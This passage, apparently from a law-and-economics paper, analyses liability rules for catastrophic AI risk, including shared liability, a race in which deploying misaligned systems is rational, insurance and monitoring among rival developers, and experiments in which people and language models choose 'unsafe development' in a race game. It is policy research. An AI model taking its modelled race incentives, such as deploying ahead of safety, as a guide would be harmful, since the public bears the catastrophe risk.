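Minor incidents are more common than catastrophes but may follow a different pattern. In a second paper, *Externalities in Public Facility Use*, Vickrey (1970) reported that states with denser traffic had more injury and property claims per vehicle but fewer deaths per mile. Someone with only the claims data would have expected deaths to rise with density too. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic also examined deaths. Their estimates suggested that denser traffic raised fatality rates in high-density states, but the effect was not statistically significant. If the pattern is hard to establish for road deaths, which number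 in the tens of thousands a year, it will be harder still to establish for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year and the industry then doubles its activity. The annual risk becomes 10% if it is proportional to activity and 20% if it grows with the square of activity. Someone who thought the two equally likely would, after a year without a catastrophe, raise the probability of the proportional version only from 50% to 53%. A catastrophe in that year would raise the probability of the squared version to 67%. To become 95% confident that the risk was proportional, this person would need 25 years without a catastrophe at the doubled level of activity. Even if the risk was proportional, the chance of 25 such years would be about 7%.

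## Whether a developer that slows down still pays

Even if total risk is proportional to activity, liability by share gives a developer the right incentive only if its share falls when it slows down. In the original example, each of 30 units of activity adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe costing $900 billion. If one of the three developers cuts its activity from 10 units to 5, the risk falls to 25% and expected harm falls by $45 billion to $225 billion. With a responsive share, the developer pays a fifth of that, or $45 billion, which saves it the full $45 billion. Its rivals still pay $90 billion each. With a fixed share of one third, it pays $75 billion and saves only $15 billion. Its two rivals save the other $30 billion without slowing down, because their bills also fall to $75 billion each.

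The difference is larger if the developer stops altogether. It then pays nothing with a responsive share, but with a fixed share it still owes 60, a third of the 180 in expected harm that its rivals cause. Under the fixed share, stopping therefore saves the developer only 30, even though it removes 90 in expected harm.

### The size of a bill and the reward for slowing down

A developer's incentive to slow down depends on how much its bill changes when its behavior does. Both rules start with a bill of 90, but one more unit costs the developer 9 with a responsive share and 3 with a fixed one. A flat fee of 90 would raise as much money as either rule but give the developer no reason to slow down. Neither would a flat fee of 200, unless it drove the developer out of business.

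Suppose another unit is worth 27 to a developer at first, and 1.8 less for each unit it has already done. After 10 units, another is worth 9, which equals the harm it adds, so the developer should stop there. With a fixed share, all three developers go on to 13.3 units each, and the risk rises to 40%. The ten extra units are worth 60 to the developers but add 90 to expected harm.

With a responsive share, a developer that adds a unit of activity pays for both the extra risk and the increase in its share. With a fixed share, it pays only for the extra risk, so it pays exactly its share of the harm it adds, however the developers' risks combine. When risk grows with the square of activity and an extra unit adds 18 of harm, each of three equal developers pays 6 for that unit under fixed shares and 12 under responsive shares. When risks are independent and total 75%, responsive shares overcharge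 by 78%, but fixed shares charge only a third of the correct amount. With ten equal developers, fixed shares would charge a tenth.

A developer's share can also fall too slowly after it cuts its activity. Suppose the law bases shares on activity in the current year and the previous four, and a developer halves its activity for one year before returning to 10 units. Its share falls only to 45/145, or 31%, and it saves about 20 that year. It saves about 6 more in each of the next four years, until the slow year drops out of the calculation, for a total of 45, the full value of the harm it prevented. That delay might be acceptable in an industry that changes slowly, but in an 18-month race most of the money would come too late.

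If the law measures each developer's share by sales, a developer that stops training new models but keeps selling its old ones may be unable to reduce its share for a long time. The DES companies were in that position by the time of *Hymowitz*.

### Competing firms under a market-share rule

*Should environment be a concern for competition policy* (Charreire and Langlais, 2020) models n identical firms that sell the same product and cause one indivisible environmental harm. Each firm decides how much to produce and how much to spend on safety equipment. Expected harm is hQ², where Q is the firms' total output and h is a probability that falls as they spend more on safety. Courts cannot tell what each firm did, so they divide the damages either equally or by market share, and the paper compares these two rules.

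If each firm produces q, one more unit of output adds 2nhq to expected harm. The firm that produces it pays 2hq with equal shares and (1 + n)hq with market shares. With three firms, it pays a third of the added harm under equal shares and two thirds under market shares, the same fractions as in the AI example with squared risk. A market-share rule therefore restrains output more than an equal-share rule.

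The market-share rule does nothing extra for safety, because a developer's market share depends on how much it sells, not on how careful it is. As in Shavell's example, a firm receives only part of the benefit of the harm it prevents, which here is 1/n under either rule. In equilibrium, firms spend less on safety under the market-share rule because they produce less and so have less harm to prevent. When more firms enter the market, their total safety spending falls, even though more of them are contributing.

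Charreire and Langlais propose multiplying the damages by the number of firms. With triple damages, each of three firms gets the full benefit of its own safety spending. Each also pays exactly the harm its extra output adds if the damages are split equally, but twice that if courts split them by market share. Charreire and Langlais therefore prefer equal shares with multiplied damages. Like Holmstrom's solution for teams, this requires the members of a group to pay more in total than the harm they cause.

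Their objection to overcharging is that firms with market power already produce too little, because holding back output keeps prices up. AI developers racing for a prize produce too much, so an overcharge could help. In the earlier example with squared risk and a prize of 300, the right charge at 10 units each was 24, made up of 18 for the harm and 6 for the prize. The charge under responsive shares is 12, so double damages would raise it to exactly 24. But if the shares did not depend on safety, double damages would still give a developer only two thirds of the benefit of making its runs safer. Fixing that would require another measure, such as a testing standard or shares weighted by risk.

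### Why a shared loss drops out of a race to deploy

Fixed shares still provide some incentive in these examples, because a developer that slows down reduces the total risk and pays a fraction of a smaller bill. Tan analyzes a race in which even that incentive disappears. Two developers or countries are close to artificial general intelligence, and each has to decide whether to deploy it first. The one that does becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Their expected payoffs are

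Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a system that works as intended, π is the probability that it does, and S is the fraction of the value that goes to the follower. I is the leader's cost of deploying. If the system is misaligned, it causes a global catastrophe in which the leader and the follower each lose D, whichever one deployed it.

Each contender deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when they are compared, and the threshold for deployment is

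V = I / [π(1 − 2S)].

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, S is zero and D is 250. The threshold for V is then 12.5. If V is 50, the leader expects 40 − 50 − 10 = −20 and the follower expects −50. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. The leader does not break even until V reaches 75. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 75 the "suicide region".

A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If D doubles to 500, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile rises from 75 to 137.5, while the value at which the contenders deploy stays at 12.5. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race by convincing everyone that D was larger than they had thought.

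A planner who counted both contenders' losses would wait until V reached [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, or 137.5 in the example with D at 250. Tan proves that, when S is zero, liability on the deployer alone produces this threshold if it equals 2D, or 500. That amount is the contenders' total loss, not double damages. It has to include the deployer's own loss of 250 because that loss does not deter the deployer, which would suffer it even if its rival deployed instead. With three contenders, the liability would have to be 3D.

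Tan describes this liability in two ways that would require very different amounts. In the equation, the leader pays 500 only if the system turns out to be misaligned, which has a probability of 20%. In the text, a developer posts collateral before deploying and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Tan chose this trigger because nobody could collect damages after global ruin. If forfeiture is certain, collateral of 100 is enough to raise the threshold to 137.5, and collateral of 500 would raise it to 637.5. The rule in the text would therefore work as a fine for skipping certification, and it would need only a fifth of the amount in the equation. A developer with a certificate would owe nothing, so the pressure to deploy before its rival would return once it was certified.

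### Dividing the damages between leader and follower

Tan does not consider damages that both contenders pay, but they are easy to add. Suppose a catastrophe leads to damages of E, owed to the public, and a developer pays the fraction a of them if it led and the fraction b if it followed. The threshold becomes

V = [I + (1 − π)(a − b)E] / [π(1 − 2S)].

The shares a and b affect the threshold only through the difference between them. If E is 500 and the leader and follower split it equally, the threshold is 12.5, the same as with no liability. If the leader pays 70% and the follower 30%, the threshold is 62.5. If the leader pays everything, it is 137.5.

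That last figure matches the planner's threshold because E happens to equal the contenders' combined losses. If the public lost 500 on top of those losses, the planner would wait until V reached 262.5, and the deployer would have to owe 1,000.

A 70/30 split has this effect only if the larger share goes to whichever company deploys. Suppose a statute instead assigned 70% to one company and 30% to the other, based on last year's revenue. After a catastrophe, the first would owe 350 and the second 150, whether they had led or followed. For each company, a − b would be zero, so the split would give neither a reason to wait, and both would still deploy at 12.5.

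Sharing the prize raises these thresholds by shrinking the denominator. If the follower received a quarter of the system's value, each threshold would double. If it received about 45%, the threshold without liability would be 137.5.

Shared liability can be worse than no liability if each contender thinks its own system is safer. Suppose each believes that its own system has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 250 and no liability, the threshold falls to −18.75, so a contender would deploy a system that earned nothing just to keep its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. Equal shares of 500 in damages lower the threshold further, to −50, because the contender now loses 500 instead of 250 if the rival causes a catastrophe. Placing all the damages on the deployer raises the threshold to 106.25. The belief is plausible, since Tan finds versions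 of this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

This all assumes that if one contender waits, the other deploys at once and creates the same risk. If one developer can lower the total risk by slowing down, as in the three-developer example, a fixed share still gives it some incentive to do so. That incentive may be too weak in a race, because a saving of 15 for every 45 of harm prevented has to make up for a lower chance of winning the prize, which is the larger part of Gan's hurdle.

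### The case for making rivals pay

Some lawyers favor making developers pay for their rivals' catastrophes because it gives them a stake in what their rivals do. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

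Each company's share of the shortfall would depend on how risky it is. A formula could estimate that risk from the company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses financial measures to set what banks pay for deposit insurance. A company that reduced its own risk would owe less when a rival failed.

Spreading losses across companies can make them careless, which economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main safeguard is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other companies pay nothing until the responsible company has used up its own ability to pay. Friedman recognizes that bankrupting a developer could be a mistake if it was close to a breakthrough in safety, or if less careful owners might buy its assets. The law could instead require the others to start paying once losses exceeded a fixed sum or a percentage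 of the responsible company's ability to pay, or when an agency decided that they should. The responsible company might then have to repay them over time.

Suppose each of the three developers has assets of 400, and investigators can trace a catastrophe costing 900. Under ordinary strict liability, the responsible developer pays 400 and the victims bear the other 500. Under Friedman's rule, the other two developers cover that 500 by paying 250 each. If a developer adds one unit of activity, which raises the risk by one percentage point, its own expected liability rises by 4 under either rule. Friedman's rule shifts the remaining 5 from the victims to the developer's rivals, so the industry as a whole bears the full 9, but the developer's own incentive to slow down is no stronger than under strict liability.

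Friedman answers the moral hazard objection by arguing that companies that cannot pay for a catastrophe already take risks at the public's expense. Other AI companies are better placed than the public to do something about those risks, and the more reckless they expect a rival to become, the more reason they have to watch it.

Developers might also make deals with each other. If the extra unit is worth 5 to the developer, it goes ahead, because the unit costs it only 4. Its rivals together lose 5, so they could offer it anything between 1 and 5 to hold back, and all three would be better off. Safety research could spread for the same reason. Suppose one developer finds a technique that halves the risk of everyone's training runs. Under ordinary liability, the developer saves 20 by using the technique and nothing more by giving it to rivals. Under residual liability, giving it away saves the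 developer a further 25. Friedman expects companies to share such tools, agree on safety practices and submit to outside audits, and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any legal doubt about doing so.

Companies could also insure one another. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman gives the example of large American law firms, which compete hard for clients but jointly own insurers that cover their liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favors an insurer owned by the frontier AI companies. It argues that they already share a kind of liability through their collective reputation, since an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would hurt all of them.

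The formula for dividing the shortfall raises the same questions as any other way of setting shares. If it gave equal weight to computing power and revenue, a developer that halved its computing power but kept its revenue would cut its share from 33% to 27%. The share would fall to 20% if the formula used computing power alone. None of the three suggested measures accounts for how thoroughly a company tests its models.

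Adding residual liability to Tan's race reveals a more serious problem. The table shows the value at which the contenders deploy, assuming damages of 500 and the same I, π and S as before. Under ordinary liability, the leader pays what it can and the follower pays nothing. Under residual liability, the follower covers as much of the shortfall as its assets allow.

| Assets of each contender | Damages collected, ordinary liability | Deployment threshold, ordinary liability | Damages collected, residual liability | Deployment threshold, residual liability |
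|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 62.5 | 400 | 12.5 |
| 300 | 300 | 87.5 | 500 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 400 | 112.5 | 500 | 87.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 137.5 | 500 | 137.5 |

Residual liability gets more money to victims when the leader cannot pay in full. But it makes coming second more expensive, so both contenders deploy sooner. When each has assets of only 200, a catastrophe bankrupts both, whichever one caused it, and the threshold drops to its level without liability. An exhaustion threshold does not prevent this, since the leader in the table already pays everything it has. Friedman's proposal therefore depends on the follower being able to stop the leader, not just having a reason to.

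### Whether rivals could restrain one another

Watching a competitor costs money, and the benefits go to everyone who would have had to pay. In the example with assets of 400, each rival loses 2.5 when a developer adds a unit. If preventing that unit by watching the developer cost 3, neither rival would do it alone, even though it would save the two of them 5 in total. With ten developers dividing the same shortfall, each rival would lose only about 0.6.

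A joint insurer could solve this problem by monitoring on behalf of all of them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for a specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that would cover a few large developers for catastrophic risks only. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, does not think this would happen without a law requiring the coverage. The law would also have to stop a developer from setting up its own insurer.

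Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share matters more to them and a startup that falls behind may lose its investors long before it causes a catastrophe. Competition encourages developers to fix common faults that annoy customers, such as chatbots that make things up, but gives them little reason to work on rare disasters. An insurer does not have to choose between spending on safety and spending on speed, so it could insist on precautions that a developer would skip.

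However, insurance, like a share of the damages, gives a developer the right incentive only if what the developer pays depends on how it behaves. If the premium stays the same when a developer speeds up, the developer pays nothing for the extra risk and has less reason to be careful than it had without coverage. To prevent this, the insurer would have to raise the premium as activity increased or make coverage conditional on the developer's behavior, and both would require knowing what was happening inside the company.

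In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model of cooperation, two firms can see each other's released models but learn about internal progress only after a delay. Each firm keeps its development in step with safety research as long as its rival seems to be doing the same. If it discovers that the rival has been racing, it races too, and neither slows down again. Because a firm that cheats keeps any lead it has gained, the threat of a race deters cheating only if the cheating is discovered soon enough.

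Suppose a firm's profit grows at 30% a year when it alone advances at full speed and shrinks at 20% a year when only its rival does. Safety research advances at half of full speed, the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Keeping pace with safety research is then worth ten times a firm's current annual profit. If the hazard is 6% a year and internal progress stays hidden for two years, cheating is worth 10.9 times current annual profit, so the agreement collapses. At the same hazard, it holds if progress stays hidden for no more than about a year. At a 10% hazard, it holds even if progress stays hidden for up to 5.8 years.

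With these numbers, monitoring matters only if the hazard is between 5% and 15% a year. Below 5%, no amount of monitoring can sustain restraint, because both firms do better by racing. At 15% or more, restraint can survive any delay in detection. Between those levels, the longest delay it can survive also depends on how fast the industry moves. If profits, hazard and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks, which is less time than a developer might spend testing a finished model before releasing it.

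Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. With an outside evaluator, competitors would also not need to inspect each other's laboratories, where they might learn more about making models powerful than about making them safe.

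Monitoring can also make a race more dangerous. Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race while both contenders are far from deployment, since neither has to fear a surprise. Near the end, a contender that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system first. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish cheating because the race continues after they discover it, but in Tan's model the first deployment decides the race, so there is no later chance to punish anyone. Residual liability would add to the pressure to rush, because a contender that held back would still have to help pay if its rival's system caused a catastrophe. Tan recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize. It might also help if evaluators told rivals only whether a developer was keeping to an agreed pace, and not how close it was to deploying. However, news that the developer had broken the agreement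 could set off the same rush.

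## Whether slowing down matters if rivals would build anyway

The earlier measure of the harm a developer adds held its rivals' activity constant, but real rivals may react. If a developer gives up a training run, a competitor may hire its engineers, buy its chips, win its customers and do the run instead. If the replacement is complete and equally dangerous, the total risk stays the same. Charging the developer for its share of the risk would then cost it money, and might make it lose its place in the market, without making anyone safer.

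AI companies themselves argue that slowing down alone may do little if rivals keep building. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads and could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In February, the company had weakened a safety pledge and said it would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it, Dawn reported. American developers and officials also fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

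The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* argues that a laboratory with poor security has no excuse just because another laboratory is equally careless. That is reasonable as a point about blame, but a charge meant to prevent harm also has to change the outcome. Whether it does depends on who else pays and how the developers' risks combine.

### If every developer pays

Suppose a training run would earn 5 for whichever developer does it and add 9 to expected harm. Any of three developers could do the run, but it is worth doing only once. If each developer pays only for the difference it makes, the charge is zero for all three, because another would do the run anyway. One of them does it, and society loses 4 overall. If the charge is 9, the run is unprofitable for all three. When one developer turns it down, its rivals have no reason to do it instead, because they would face the same charge.

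A rival that would build anyway if there were no charge might not build if it had to pay one. A charge that applies to every developer therefore has to ignore how rivals would react. Otherwise, each developer would be exempt on the grounds that its rivals would build anyway, when they might do so only because they were exempt too.

A formula makes this more general. Suppose one unit of a developer's activity adds h to expected harm. For each unit it gives up, a rival adds φ units, each of which adds k to expected harm and costs the rival a charge of t. A rival that expands until another unit is worth no more than its charge gains t from that unit. Each replacement unit therefore costs society k − t, and the best charge on the first developer is

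h − φ(k − t).

If the rival pays for all the harm it adds, t equals k and the charge is simply h, however many units the rival would replace. (The formula leaves out profits that only move from one company to another, which call for the separate surcharge on the prize.)

Many people in the industry want a rule that binds everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary. Someone can consistently believe that a rule for all AI companies would achieve a lot even if restraint by one company would achieve little.

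### If some rivals pay nothing

A foreign developer may be outside the law's jurisdiction, and a startup with few assets can pay only part of what it owes. If a rival pays nothing, t is zero and the best charge on the others falls to h − φk.

Suppose each unit adds 9 to expected harm, whoever does it, and the rival replaces half of every unit that a developer gives up. Giving up a unit then prevents only 4.5 of harm, so the best charge is 4.5. A charge of 9 would make the developer give up a unit worth 6 to it, even though this prevents only 4.5 of harm. If the rival could pay for a third of the harm it adds, or 3 per unit, the best charge would be 9 − 0.5 × (9 − 3) = 6.

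The charge can also turn negative. If the rival replaces three quarters of each unit and its units are twice as dangerous, each unit the developer gives up removes 9 of expected harm but leads the rival to add 13.5. The best policy toward that developer alone would be to pay it 4.5 per unit to keep building.

Liability by share normally charges too little, but it can happen to charge the right amount when a rival would replace some of the activity that developers give up. Suppose risk grows with the square of total activity, and each of three equal developers pays 12 for a unit of activity that adds 18 to the risk. If a newcomer beyond the law's reach would replace a third of whatever they gave up, giving up a unit would reduce the risk by only 12, so 12 would be the right charge.

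Letting developers use this formula in their own defense would be risky because each has a reason to describe its rivals as numerous, fast and reckless. Tan found that the heads of several AI companies already consider their own systems safer than their rivals', which cannot be true of all of them. If two developers each persuaded a court that the other was more dangerous, neither would pay and neither would slow down. A regulator could instead make one adjustment for the whole industry, based on evidence about developers outside its jurisdiction.

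Extending the charge to the rival would be better than reducing it for everyone else. In the example with the more dangerous rival, making that rival pay for the harm it causes would raise the best charge on the safer developer from −4.5 to 9. A government usually can't tax a foreign lab's training runs, but it could charge any company that wants to sell AI in its market.

Rivals need time to catch up. If a rival would build the same system six months later, the first developer's restraint gives safety researchers six more months before the system exists. Anyone who argues that a rival would build it anyway therefore has to estimate how soon.

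### If either developer alone would cause the whole harm

Sometimes a second developer adds no further damage. Suppose two developers could each earn 300 by building a system that would cause a catastrophe costing 1,000. The damage is 1,000 whether one builds or both do. Together they could gain at most 600, so neither should build.

If each developer pays only for the harm it adds, one that builds alone owes 1,000, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if both build, the catastrophe would still have happened if either one had held back, so neither pays. Each keeps 300, and the victims bear the full 1,000. Neither developer has a reason to stop, because stopping alone would cost it 300 and wouldn't prevent the catastrophe.

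Splitting liability equally prevents this outcome. If both developers build, each owes 500, which is more than it earns, and a developer that builds alone owes the full 1,000, so each is better off not building, whatever its rival does. Liability by share works better here than a charge for added harm because it makes each developer weigh its gain against its share of the total damage. If each would earn 600, equal shares would let both build, as they should, because their combined gain of 1,200 would exceed the harm.

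As in Tan's race, the shares must depend on who builds. With a fixed share of one half, a developer would owe 500 for its rival's catastrophe even if it didn't build, so building would earn it 300 without increasing what it owes.

A tax of 1,000 on each developer that builds, equal to the harm it would add if the other held back, would also work. When risks overlap this much, the regulator has to calculate each developer's added harm by assuming rivals behave as it wants them to. If it assumed they would behave as they do in the race, the tax would be zero.

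When either developer alone would have caused the catastrophe, lawyers say it has multiple sufficient causes. Under the usual legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, so neither developer caused the catastrophe. Lando and Schweizer give an example with two firms that can each spend 49 to avoid polluting a river. If one pollutes, 70 fish worth 1 each die, and if both pollute, 100 die. Both firms should avoid polluting. But when both pollute, each is responsible under the usual test for only 30 fish, so it would rather pay 30 than spend 49.

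Shavell showed in 1980 that the efficient outcome is always stable under this test, because a firm that expects the other to be careful will be careful too. Lando and Schweizer show that the careless outcome can be stable as well. They prove this for negligence and note that it also holds for strict liability. They propose making the firms' liabilities add up to the whole harm. Under the Shapley value, each firm would pay 50, the average of 70 and 30. That is just enough to make it spend 49 on prevention.

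American courts have often reached a similar result without relying on economic arguments. The current Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, treats each of several acts as a cause of a harm if any one of them alone would have caused it at the same time. In one Florida case, a man died of two gunshot wounds, either of which would have killed him. His bulletproof vest was defective, and although a sound one could have stopped only one of the bullets, his family won on appeal against the maker. But courts have not been consistent. In a 1928 Alabama case, a company that had leased out a car with defective brakes was not held liable for an accident because the driver had not tried to brake.

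With three or more developers, there may be no single system that was either necessary or sufficient to cause the catastrophe. In the standard example, three people push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. Under the Restatement's test, all three would be liable, because each belonged to some group whose acts were sufficient only with that person's push.

These rules apply only to rivals that built something. A developer whose system causes a catastrophe this year can't invoke them on the grounds that a rival would have finished its own system next year. Lando and Schweizer suggest that when parties act one after another, holding the first one liable may be enough.

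How much this problem matters for AI depends on whether different developers' systems would fail together. In a 2023 survey cited by Oxford Law Blogs, the median AI expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event. Suppose each of two systems had an independent 5% chance of causing the loss of 1,000. The first would create expected harm of 50 and the second would add 47.5, so charging for added harm would work almost perfectly. But if both would fail for the same reason, such as an unsolved control problem, the second would add nothing. Developers that each expected to earn 15 could then both build without paying, despite the expected harm of 50. People who think every developer faces the same unsolved danger therefore have the most reason to prefer charging by share to charging for added harm.

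Under a charge for added harm, the outcome also depends on what developers expect each other to do. In the example with certain damage of 1,000, a developer builds if it is more than 70% sure that its rival will, because its expected bill is then below 300. A developer that announces it will build regardless could therefore help bring about the outcome in which both build and neither pays. Lando and Schweizer cite an experiment on a similar coordination problem in which most people at first made the equivalent of the inefficient choice and moved toward the efficient one only with repeated play, which AI developers might not get.

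### How rivals respond in Gan's model

Gan used the takeoff model to calculate how two rivals would respond if one developer slowed down. When all three race, each spends 50% of its computing power on research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the share it would choose under a common rule, the other two cut theirs to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule that brought all three to 0.06% would lower the risk to 6%, so one developer slowing down alone achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction. If one developer cuts only to 10%, its rivals cut to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, which is 30% of the reduction that a common rule at 10% would achieve.

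Most of the benefit does not depend on the rivals' response. If they stayed at 50%, the developer that cut research to 0.06% would still lower the risk from 75% to about 61% by removing most of its own third of the hazard. The 27% figure also understates the restraint's value as a first step, because the restraint achieves about 41% of the common rule's reduction in cumulative hazard. The probability falls less because the two developers still racing would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

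The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With one competitor far behind, each has an almost even chance of winning, so its expected stake is larger. Another month's lead would raise that chance by about 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.7, but relative to the stake, the gain falls from 2.5% to about 2.3%.

If the prize is small, the stake grows less and rivals may speed up instead. For a small cut by one of N equal developers, Gan finds that rivals slow down if

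Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller, where Π is the prize and B is the value of each developer's other business. With three developers the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a very small cut has no effect on rivals in either direction. With four developers, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times B. The threshold is lower for a large cut. By the same reasoning, if one of three developers fell completely out of contention, the other two would slow down as long as the prize was worth more than B.

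The model only partly tests the claim that rivals would fill the gap. Each developer has its own computing power, which grows at the same rate whatever the others do, so rivals cannot take over the chips or engineers of a developer that slows down. Developers moving at the same pace are also equally dangerous. Both assumptions favor restraint. On the other hand, a developer that slows down in the model gives its spare computing power to customers, when it could instead do safety research with it and share the results with rivals.

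In the model, a voluntary promise to slow down would be hard to keep even if every developer made it, because each would gain by speeding up again. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord could make development safer but would not slow the race.

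### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

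Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward.

Participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The preplanned comparison between 60% and 90% showed no difference. In simple comparisons, the 10% group, which was added later, made significantly more unsafe choices than the other two, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and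 attitude to risk, and allowed for dependence between paired players.

The payoffs may explain why a 90% maximum had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development for a single round, that player would win outright and face only a 10% chance of a setback, so their expected earnings would rise to about 99 points. A player who always chose safe development against an opponent who never did would earn only 5.4 points.

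The opponent's last choice seemed to matter more than the maximum risk. In a regression that controlled for players' positions and earlier choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had just made one. If companies behaved the same way, one developer's restraint would encourage its rivals to slow down, and φ in the formula above would be negative. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the effect was weaker and only borderline significant in the statistical model they had planned. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is also thin. In the full regressions, the effect was barely significant with each player's first choice included (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113).

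### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often the models chose unsafe development in ten races at each risk level, next to the results for people from the second round onward.

| Players | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
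|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Google's three Gemini models made fewer unsafe choices as the risk rose, while OpenAI's two small models showed no such trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reacted most strongly, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its behavior was closer than people's to the predictions of the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for the game. At its main setting, that model predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%.

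Adding competitors did not consistently make the models choose unsafe development more often. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures are weak evidence for or against Gan's prediction that developers race harder when there are more of them.

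The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The models' choices also depended on the wording of the instructions. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

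### How closely the setback resembles liability

The setback in these experiments is similar to Tan's deployer-only liability, since only the winner of the race can suffer it. It also grows with the player's own unsafe choices, as liability should under a good rule. If the setback is read as a form of liability, the human results are discouraging, because raising the maximum penalty from 60% to 90% made no difference.

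But players could never lose more in a setback than they had earned in the race. This put them in the position of a company with no other assets, which earlier examples showed to be the hardest kind to deter. Tan's liability is large enough to cover both contenders' losses, and a developer with enough assets would bear all of it. In the experiment, a winner could lose at most the prize and a few points, and a player who expected to lose the race by playing safe had little to protect.

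A setback also harmed nobody else, so players had no reason to hurry to stop a more dangerous rival the way Tan's contenders might. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing liability in future experiments. In a closer test, a setback could cost the winner more than they had earned and also hurt the other player. Researchers could then compare charging the winner alone with splitting the damages between both players.
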